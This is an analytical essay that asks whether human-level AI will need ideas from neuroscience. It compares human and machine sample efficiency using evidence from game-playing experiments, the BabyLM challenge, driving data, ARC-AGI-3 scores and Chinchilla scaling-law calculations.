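# Sample Efficiency, Continual Learning and the Case for a Return to Brain-Based AI

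## How AI bypassed the brain, and the argument that it may return to it

A teenager can learn to drive a car in a few tens of hours of practice. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had logged more than 270 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The comparison is loose, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move, but it has long bothered AI researchers. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, was already using a version of it shortly before 2020 in *Learning From Observation*, where he concluded that the field was "missing something big".

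The teenager's advantage is usually called sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a certain level of skill, given what it already knows. People differ from current AI in two other ways. They keep learning all their lives without new skills erasing old ones, so an accountant who masters a new tax code does not forget how to read a balance sheet. They also learn by acting. A child knows what "heavy" means from months of picking things up, well before learning the word.

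Some neuroscientists and AI researchers infer from these differences that human-level AI, meaning a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, will need ideas from the brain. If they are right, how soon such systems arrive will depend on progress in brain science. But AI has already advanced a very long way without relying on such progress, which is a difficulty for this view. Looking at what the developers of a modern system do helps explain how.

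### How developers make a large language model

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number called a weight, and the weights hold everything the network learns. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guesses that a frontier model has about five trillion weights.

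The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The developers collect tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), by Dwarkesh's estimate, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct token. This error is near zero when *p* is near one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. The training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then moves on to the next batch of text. The network learns grammar and geography without anyone entering them by hand, because they make the next token easier to predict.

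After that comes reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward. In the early versions, people rated the model's answers, and training pushed the model towards answers they liked. Developers now rely more and more on tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests or a mathematics problem with a known solution. The model makes many attempts at each task, hundreds to thousands by Dwarkesh's account, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely next time. This works only if the model sometimes gets the right answer, so pretraining and worked examples from human experts must first make it capable of doing so. Even so, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

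The company then releases the model, usually with its weights fixed. If a user pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool, the model will often use the tool correctly. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to its current input without changing its weights. The adaptation is lost when the session ends, unless outside software saved a note. An LLM designed this way lacks continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill from a stream of experience without losing the old.

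### Why many expected the brain to come first

Before AI succeeded by other means, there was a respectable case for the brain route, which meant reaching human-level AI by first understanding or copying how the brain works. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) gives the classic version. The space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast, and probably very few of them work, so a blind search could take a very long time. But the human brain is a design that we know works, so it makes sense to study it.

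Demis Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist and went on to lead the AI company DeepMind, had made the case earlier in a set of short essays that *Nature* ran in 2012 for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Brooks took the opposite position in the same set. Hassabis wanted AI researchers to study the brain's algorithms, and even to run neuroscience experiments themselves. Brain research could suggest new algorithms, and it could also reassure engineers that an existing algorithm was worth pursuing if the brain used it too. Steve Furber, a computer engineer who built a machine for simulating networks of neurons, went further in a lecture for BCS, the British computing society. The announcement of the lecture claimed that all talk of machine intelligence is specious until we understand natural intelligence (BCS, 2015).

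This view was common but never a consensus. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked people at a machine intelligence conference how closely the first human-level machine would resemble the human brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as a brain copied into software, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected something wholly artificial, as different from the brain as planes are from birds. The sample was small and self-selected, and the split does not differ significantly from an even one.

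A larger poll followed in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had 170 replies from four groups of experts, who could tick as many promising research approaches as they liked. Algorithms from computational neuroscience got 42.0%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. The last three are more or less the recipe for an LLM, and each of them came in slightly behind neuroscience. (Copying a whole brain into software got 29.0% overall, but not one vote from the group of most-cited AI researchers.)

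Anyone who thought AI depended on advances in brain science had reason to expect it to take a long time. Müller and Bostrom reprint a 2006 conference poll about when we would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought. Half of the 89 respondents chose either "within the next 100 years or more" or "never".

The dissenting views in *Nature* hold up rather well today. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, called the habit of modelling brains and computers on each other a cul-de-sac. Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, observed that learning machines needed millions of examples where the brain needed few. He did not see this as a problem, because a computer has the memory and speed to process millions of examples, which is roughly how AI went on to develop.

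### What happened instead

Neural networks were first inspired by the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logic gates, and in the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt turned the idea into the perceptron, a simple network that adjusted its connections with experience. For decades afterwards, most AI researchers preferred to write rules by hand. Neural networks regained lasting popularity in 2012, when the image recogniser AlexNet showed how much a large network could do with enough data and computing power.

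In the following years, the most popular design for language was the recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running memory forward, using loops that look a little like the brain's. In 2017 researchers at Google replaced it with the transformer, which has no such loops. A transformer processes a whole stretch of text together, and at each position a mechanism called attention computes how much to draw on every other position available to it. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* (2025), published by the neuroscience outlet The Transmitter, singles out the transformer for both its power and its dissimilarity to the brain.

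Developers then found that they could improve transformers mostly by enlarging them. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, and no discovery about the brain accounted for the improvement. One explanation is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with a lot of computation tend to beat attempts to build in our own ways of thinking. DeepMind, the laboratory with the strongest attachment to neuroscience, had to catch up with OpenAI. AI bypassed the brain in the sense that it advanced through deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) and scale, without a prior understanding of how the brain works.

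NeuroAI is the research programme that tries to carry ideas between neuroscience and AI in both directions. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces every major leap in AI to neuroscience, which would mean that AI hardly bypassed the brain. It traces the perceptron to McCulloch and Pitts, image-recognising networks to studies of the visual cortex, and the transformer's attention to the way the cortex allocates its resources. The first two claims are solid, but the third is doubtful. Engineers introduced attention in the mid-2010s to help translation programs find the relevant words in a long sentence, and Bavaresco (2026), in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, treats its supposed origin in the brain as the latest case of people too readily crediting the brain for advances in AI.

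Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, is sympathetic to brain-inspired AI but still describes backpropagation as biologically implausible, partly because it sends error signals backwards using the same connection strengths that carried the signals forwards, whereas synapses in the brain generally run one way. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, says that biology supplied the foundation but that many of the modern advances have no clear parallel in it, which seems about right. AI's debt to biology is mostly an old one, and it would be hard to name a finding about the brain from the past forty years that OpenAI needed to build GPT-3.

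### The argument for a return

The case that the bypass is temporary has four premises.

1. People are far more sample-efficient than current AI, learn continually, and learn by acting.
2. Scale and ordinary engineering will not close these gaps.
3. Human-level or transformative AI requires closing them.
4. The missing ideas will come from studying the brain sooner than from elsewhere.

**Conclusion:** progress in neuroscience will again come before, and set the pace of, advanced AI.

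"Transformative" here means changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The conclusion amounts to a neuroscience-first ordering, in which major advances in understanding the brain come before human-level AI and make it possible.

People who make this argument tend to focus on premise 1, which has the vivid examples. But premise 1 alone does not imply anything about the future. Planes are far less efficient than albatrosses, for example, and airlines still use them. Premises 2 and 3 are needed to show that the difference is an obstacle, and even if both are true, they imply only that someone must have new ideas. Only premise 4 brings in neuroscience, so a person can be convinced that LLMs are a dead end without having any opinion about the brain.

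Premise 3 also covers two claims of different strength. A machine that matches people at everything must by definition match them at learning, but one that transforms the economy might not have to. Dwarkesh thinks the gap in sample efficiency is huge, but he points out that a company can spread even an enormous training cost over billions of sessions.

### Brain-like and brain-derived

Premise 4 is easily confused with the claim that advanced AI will end up resembling the brain. A system is brain-like if it learns in a way that resembles how the brain learns, wherever its design came from, and brain-derived if its designers worked from findings of neuroscience. A system can be one without being the other. The best-known case is temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto set out mathematically in the 1980s.

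Suppose a program is learning to play chess. It keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of how much reward it can expect from any position *s* onwards. It makes a move, collects whatever reward *r* comes at once (usually none), and finds itself in a new position *s′*. It then computes

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*),

where γ is a number a little below one that makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than the program expected, and it raises *V*(*s*) slightly; if negative, it lowers it. The program therefore does not have to wait until the end of the game to learn something. It learns whenever its own expectations shift.

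In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that certain neurons that release dopamine behave much as if they were signalling δ. They fire in a burst at an unexpected reward, hardly respond to an expected one, and go quiet when an expected reward fails to arrive. The match is imperfect, and Zador and colleagues note recent evidence that the signals vary between brain regions more than they would if they all carried the same number. It is still one of the closest correspondences anyone has found between an algorithm and a brain, and the algorithm came first. Sutton and Barto drew on psychologists' work on how animals learn when they developed temporal-difference learning, but they did not derive it from the dopamine system.

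If the AI of 2035 learns from a handful of examples and consolidates its memories overnight, that alone will not prove the argument above right. Engineers may have developed these abilities independently, with neuroscientists recognising the result afterwards. Neuroscience will have led the way only if the discovery about the brain came first and contributed to the engineering.

### Who believes what

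NeuroAI researchers such as Zador and colleagues accept nearly all of the argument. They hold that the gaps are architectural and that neuroscience finally has the tools to find out what should fill them. Brain-like AGI theorists (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) think the brain runs a kind of learning algorithm that today's AI lacks. A prominent one, Steven Byrnes, defends this position in the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026). Scaling sceptics who look to machine learning for the answer agree that something is missing, but expect to find it in better training methods or in world models, which are internal models that predict what will happen next. World models are central to LeCun's programme in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) and to several new startups. Others expect current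 methods to suffice. One reader replied to Dwarkesh that the coming models will be transformative with existing technology, and that worrying about sample efficiency means working on AI's weaknesses instead of building on its strengths.

Hassabis does not fit neatly into any of these. In 2012 he wanted AI researchers in the neuroscience laboratory. In a recent interview that Transformer quotes, he says existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. Pressed on this in an interview with CMSWire, he leaned towards thinking that some are missing. His candidates included continual learning and a memory that, like the brain's, keeps only what is important.

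## Sample efficiency and the size of the gap

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that people learn from less data than AI models do, but estimates of the gap range from a factor of a million to no gap at all. Most of that spread arises because people use the same name for different measurements.

### What the term measures

We can state a learner's sample efficiency exactly only after fixing the task, the level of skill that counts as success, the unit of data, and what the learner knows at the start. We write *n*(*K*, *s*) for the amount of data that a learner starting with knowledge *K* needs, on average, to reach skill level *s*. A smaller *n* means a more sample-efficient learner. If a person is a thousand times more sample-efficient than a machine, the machine's *n* is a thousand times the person's for the same task, skill level and unit.

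People tend to leave out *K*. Suppose a learner must find which of a million equally likely rules governs a puzzle, and each observation answers one yes-or-no question. Even a perfect learner needs about 20 observations, because each one eliminates at most half of the remaining rules, and 2²⁰ is about a million. A learner that already knows the rule is one of eight needs only three. Both follow the same procedure, but an onlooker who didn't know about the head start would credit the faster learner with a better algorithm.

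In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much a head start like this helps people. They used a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people with no instructions finished it in about a minute, using some 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of the pictures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent that earned extra reward for reaching situations it had failed to predict. It took about four million actions on either version. The agent had no prior knowledge of what the pictures represented, so replacing them did not slow it down.

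The main experiment used a larger, purpose-built game with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy. Other versions hid different kinds of cue but kept the same layout and goal. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
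| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| As with the empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All of the visual cues about objects masked together | 20 minutes |

In the last version, people wandered almost at random and died about 40 times each, compared with about three times in the original. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. To check whether the altered games were just harder to see, they ran their agent on smaller versions. Its performance hardly changed, except that it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar.

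In the robot-and-princess game, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as a person. If masking every cue slowed people there by the same factor of eleven as in the larger game, the ratio would fall to about 120. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that visual knowledge explains a large part of the difference, though not all of it. People playing the masked game could still rely on knowing that things fall, that the left arrow moves you left, and that a game has a goal. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even after playing earlier versions hundreds of times.

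(Prior knowledge can also mislead. In one small game with hidden rewards, people went straight for the princess and ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much.)

Another way to test the idea is to give a machine the knowledge. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes an agent that had built-in notions of objects, physics, other agents and goals, and learned Atari-style games about as quickly as people do. The agent's designers wrote those notions in by hand, so the result doesn't show how a machine could acquire them.

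### When to start counting

A comparison therefore depends on when we start counting data. If we start at birth, we compare a newborn with a randomly initialized network, and both learn from scratch. If we start after school, we compare an educated person learning a new skill, such as driving, with a pretrained model undergoing further training. If we start when a person and a finished model both meet an unfamiliar problem, and stop when they solve it, the model adapts only through in-context learning.

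Some of the most striking ratios mix these up. Yarrow Bouchard's *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) compares professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the game's top league. Bouchard allows the professionals a generous 23 years of practice, against 60,000 years of AlphaStar playing itself, and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. DeepMind's published training details imply closer to 13,300 years, which brings the ratio below 600. In either case, the professionals already understood concepts such as armies and retreats when they started, whereas AlphaStar started with random weights and a collection of recorded human games.

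### Words against tokens

The most quoted from-scratch comparison is about language. Dwarkesh assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to about 200 million words by age 18. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore gets about 100,000 times as much language as an 18-year-old has had, and one trained on 200 trillion gets about a million times as much.

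Other reasonable assumptions can raise or lower the ratio. Recordings of young American children suggest that they hear only a few million adult words a year. At five million a year, a person has heard 90 million words by adulthood, and the ratio for the largest training set rises above two million. But a token averages about three-quarters of a word, which lowers all these ratios by about a quarter.

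A more serious problem is that the two learners do not reach the same *s*. A frontier model has been trained on case law from dozens of jurisdictions and code in every common programming language, and it can do many things that no eighteen-year-old can. The million-fold figure compares how much data each learner consumed, not how much a model would need to match an eighteen-year-old. AI companies have had little reason to find that out, because text has been cheap and abundant.

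The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, fixes the amount of training data and compares the skill that models reach with it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes its main tracks as allowing fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words. The larger limit is about the number of words a child has heard by the age of twelve or thirteen. The fourth and latest round keeps both limits and adds a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

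The results have been better than the million-fold ratio suggests. After the first round, the organisers reported that the winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words on the competition's own tests. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text before hard text, but this mostly failed. Changes to the network and the training task helped more. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks was a model that learns by filling in hidden words and changes which words it hides as training goes on.

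Still, these models are far from matching a twelve-year-old. The tests focus heavily on grammar, and in the 2024 round most entries did little better than chance on a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world. The rules also allow ten passes through the training text and set no limit on computing power. The text itself only partly resembles what a child hears. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) puts the developmentally plausible share of the first training sets at 39%.

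*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises a deeper objection to using these models as stand-ins for human readers. With so little data, the network's design and starting weights largely determine what it learns. Psychologists should see this as a flaw unless there is independent reason to think people share those biases. It also illustrates the same point about sample efficiency as the puzzle with a million rules, that the less data a learner gets, the more its success depends on what it started with.

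### What evolution could have supplied

Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and some people count this as the human equivalent of pretraining. If they are right, comparing the words a person encounters with the tokens a model trains on leaves out most of the human data.

The genome is too small for evolution to have passed down anything like a trained LLM. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so takes two bits to record, which means the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Dwarkesh gives 3 gigabytes, which assumes a full byte per base pair.) A model with five trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, takes up 5 to 10 terabytes, or roughly ten thousand times as much. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. Even if the genome only set their strengths, it would have about one bit for every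 17,000 synapses.

Evolution could have passed down a good way of training a brain. A wiring plan, a learning rule and a set of innate rewards might all be compact, just as the program that trains an LLM is tiny compared with the LLM. Dwarkesh thinks this is the closer analogy, and it seems right. But it doesn't remove the gap in sample efficiency. If people need fewer words because evolution found a better learning method, then current AI lacks that method, which is roughly what advocates of a return to brain-based AI have been saying.

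### The other senses

Words are also a small part of what a child takes in. LeCun calculates that, once vision is counted, a child receives more data than a language model. About two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain. If each carries ten bytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 1,150 terabytes. A training set of ten trillion tokens is about 20 terabytes, so the child has received nearly 60 times as much.

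Ten bytes is probably too high. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest a figure closer to ten bits, and our two eyes see mostly the same scene. With both corrections, a twelve-year-old has received around 300 terabytes, only about four times the 80 terabytes in a more recent training set of 40 trillion tokens.

Dwarkesh gets a very different answer because he counts sensory experience in tokens. He estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which means the models have trained on between a hundred and ten thousand times as much data. A total of 100 billion is about 260 tokens per waking second, roughly what a model might use to represent one still image. Nobody knows whether that is the right rate for converting sensory experience to tokens. As Byrnes points out, frontier models also train on images and video, and a fair count would have to include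 those.

Looking at people who do not receive all this data is a better way to settle the matter. Byrnes estimates that vision accounts for more than 99% of the sensory information that reaches the brain. Yet people blind from birth are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at things that directly require sight. Helen Keller lost both her sight and her hearing at nineteen months and went on to earn a university degree. Dwarkesh also cites deaf people who rely on signing and reading, but this evidence is weaker because a deaf child of signing parents may take in about as much language as a hearing child.

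These cases make it hard to believe that the volume of sensory data explains human learning. But the kind of data may matter, because a deafblind child can still pick things up, drop them, and pull at an adult's sleeve to see what happens.

Researchers can also train a model on the data that a child gets. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of six and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours. The network learned only by matching frames of the video with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. When given a word and four pictures, it picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

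So a general learning method with no built-in concept of an object can connect some words to things using very little of a child's experience. But the test covered only 22 words, most of them for concrete things such as a ball or a car. A typical two-year-old says a few hundred words and has started to combine them.

### Driving lessons

If we count only the experience a person gets after school, childhood no longer explains why they learn a new skill faster than a model, because the model has had its pretraining too. Driving is the usual example, although self-driving companies do not start from a system with anything much like a teenager's general education.

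Dwarkesh finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager learning to drive, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience as well as 20 hours of practice. The ratio depends a good deal on the company. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 270 million driverless miles come to about 11 million hours. That is over 500,000 times as long as the teenager's practice, but only a little over a hundred times a sixteen-year-old's waking life. Tesla's customers have driven about ten billion miles with its supervised system, which at the same speed is more than 4,000 times a sixteen-year-old's waking life.

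These are miles driven, which may be more or fewer than the miles a system needed to learn. Robotaxis must also meet a higher standard than newly qualified teenagers, who crash far more often than experienced drivers. No regulator would accept a robotaxi that crashed as often as those teenagers do.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to count a person's driving lessons and ignore the years of experience before them. He therefore imagines letting any general learning algorithm we know of spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then giving it 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. If this produced a competent driver, he argues, somebody would surely have done it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He concludes that the brain can do something no existing algorithm can, even when both have the same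 data available.

Another possible explanation is that a car cannot carry a very large model. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion weights at four bits each. That is about 150 times fewer than Dwarkesh's guess for a frontier model and 3,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same level, so some of those millions of miles may be making up for a small computer. Byrnes does not accept that this accounts for the difference, and I think he has the better argument.

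 A laboratory could run his test in a data centre with a simulated car, where the size of the onboard computer would not matter.

The gap also appears in robotics and office work. Dwarkesh notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended jobs with one. For each office skill, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write worked examples and marking guides, whereas an educated person, he says, doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. The model then practises each task far more than a student, who might do a textbook problem once or twice.

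This is strong evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence of its size. A company that can sell a skill to millions of customers will keep buying data as long as the model keeps improving, well past the point where a human trainee would start work.

### Unfamiliar games

In 2026, AI has changed most in how it adapts within a task. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designed a benchmark to compare how efficiently people and models adapt. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's 135 small video games, which are played on a grid of coloured cells and have no instructions, words or familiar symbols. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win.

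The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and a model takes *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. There is no penalty for reasoning between moves, however long it takes.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own memory features. With those features and its maximum reasoning setting, the model took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. In November, the ARC Prize results page listed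 GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Scores depend heavily on the software used to run the model. In the standard version, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that these features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to the popular comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different software. But with the standard software for both models, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months. Poor memory and a weaker model therefore each explain some of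 what looked like slow learning.

The human baseline is reasonably demanding. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on 458 members of the public. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. In the 25 public games, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it, so GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the typical person who succeeded.

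It is harder to say what the models already knew. The foundation believes that earlier models had, in effect, practised for its previous benchmarks. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours, although its instructions didn't mention that numbering. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. That rules out simple memorisation, but a model could still have trained on thousands of similar games, and OpenAI does not publish its training data.

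The models also do far more computation. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Sample efficiency does not count this computation, because it uses no new data. The games are short and have fixed rules, so they test how quickly a player can understand a small closed world.

### The gap that remains

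In a task of that kind, the best models now need no more experience than people do, and often less. People who still cite slow adaptation to new puzzles as the main example of what AI lacks are relying on evidence from before September 2026.

A gap in sample efficiency almost certainly remains for learning from scratch, but nobody has measured it well. The million-fold ratio compares a teenager's experience with the training data of a model that knows far more than any teenager. BabyLM shows that existing methods can learn a good deal of grammar, but much less general knowledge, from about as many words as a child encounters. Any remaining advantage the child has must come from some mixture of a better learning method and better data, and the experiments so far cannot separate the two.

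The gap between people and models is clearest in skills that take a person weeks or months to learn. A new employee starts with a general education, watches colleagues, makes mistakes, and after a few months does the job well. A pretrained model can follow a manual immediately, but to become reliably good at something unfamiliar, it usually needs further training on far more examples than the employee ever sees. Twenty-minute puzzle games don't test this kind of learning. A fair test would give a model only the documents, practice and corrections that one trainee receives, then judge both on the same work.

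## Can scale and better training close the data gap?

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers will increasingly have to get more out of the same text, either by enlarging the model or by changing how they train it. If either approach closes the gap with people, premise 2 of the argument for a return to the brain fails, at least for data.

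### What a larger model would save

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team went on to train:

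*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, the average of −log *p* over text the model has not seen before. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know which word a writer will choose next. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from a finite model, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly these two extra losses shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The team fitted the constants *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to its results.

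Dwarkesh uses this law to work out how much data a developer could save by making a model larger. His starting point is a compute-optimal model, whose developer has divided a fixed budget of computation between size and data so as to get the lowest loss. Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. This lowers the size term by *a*% and raises the data term by *b*%. At the best division the two changes cancel out, which means that

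*a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ.

The size term is therefore *b*/*a* times the data term, and the two together are (1 + *b*/*a*) times the data term. If *N* now grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow by a factor of (1 + *b*/*a*) before the loss returns to where it started. Because the data term is proportional to 1/*D*ᵇ, the developer can divide the amount of data by

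(1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*).

With the original constants, *a* = 0.3392 and *b* = 0.2849, the saving is about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed that these constants were off because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the original results from a chart and refitted the formula. Their values, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658, reduce the saving to about 7.

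So if a compute-optimal model needs 20 trillion tokens, an infinitely large one would still need nearly 3 trillion, about 14,000 times the 200 million words that a person encounters by adulthood. A more realistic model, 20 times larger than the compute-optimal one, would need about a quarter as many tokens as it does. Dwarkesh rounds the maximum reduction to a factor of ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

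### How far to trust the calculation

The factor of seven applies only to a model that starts out compute-optimal. Companies often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. By the corrected fit, an infinitely large model would need less than 1/160 as much text to match the loss of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. This lends some support to the idea that a self-driving system needs more data because its onboard computer is small. The largest models have less to gain from added size. Dwarkesh guesses that they have five trillion weights. At the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, a model of that size should be trained on 100 trillion tokens, which is within his range for how much training data such models get.

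The Chinchilla law also treats the effects of model size and data as independent, so it predicts that an extra token helps a large model exactly as much as a small one. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the two interact. When fitted to a large collection of training runs, this formula had about a third of the Chinchilla law's error in predicting the loss of larger models, and less than half in predicting the effect of more data. The two were about equally accurate for the most distant predictions. An interaction would change the factor of seven, but it would not necessarily remove the limit.

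A bigger worry is that the brain is far outside the range of the original experiments. Hoffmann's team trained models with up to about 16 billion weights on up to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar amounts of computation. A person has heard or read only about two words for every million synapses in their brain. We shouldn't expect the formula to be reliable at that ratio, and the five runs suggest that, with ordinary training, a huge network trained on little data does worse than the formula predicts.

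Loss also may not measure what people are good at. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do. By that measure, a person who has encountered 200 million words is a rather poor learner, yet people were far better than GPT-2 at nearly everything else. The Chinchilla law therefore can't place people on any curve, because their advantage lies in abilities that loss captures badly. Dwarkesh's calculation still supports the narrower conclusion he needs, that enlarging today's largest models while training them in the same way would probably cut their need for data by less than a factor of ten.

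### Is the brain just a very large network?

Some researchers think that the brain's size explains much of its sample efficiency. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) at Q Labs, a small company, count each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses as a weight, or parameter. By that count, a person has 500,000 weights for every word heard or read, whereas a Chinchilla-style model has one weight for every 20 tokens. The two ratios differ by a factor of ten million, and the researchers infer that current networks are too small by the same factor.

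This makes some sense, because a person can hear only so many words in a lifetime, while extra synapses require only more energy. Natural selection could therefore favour an enormous network that learns a lot from little data. AI companies have had abundant text and expensive chips, which favours smaller networks trained on more data. Byrnes, who thinks the brain uses a different kind of algorithm, concedes that this explanation is coherent but rejects it, partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

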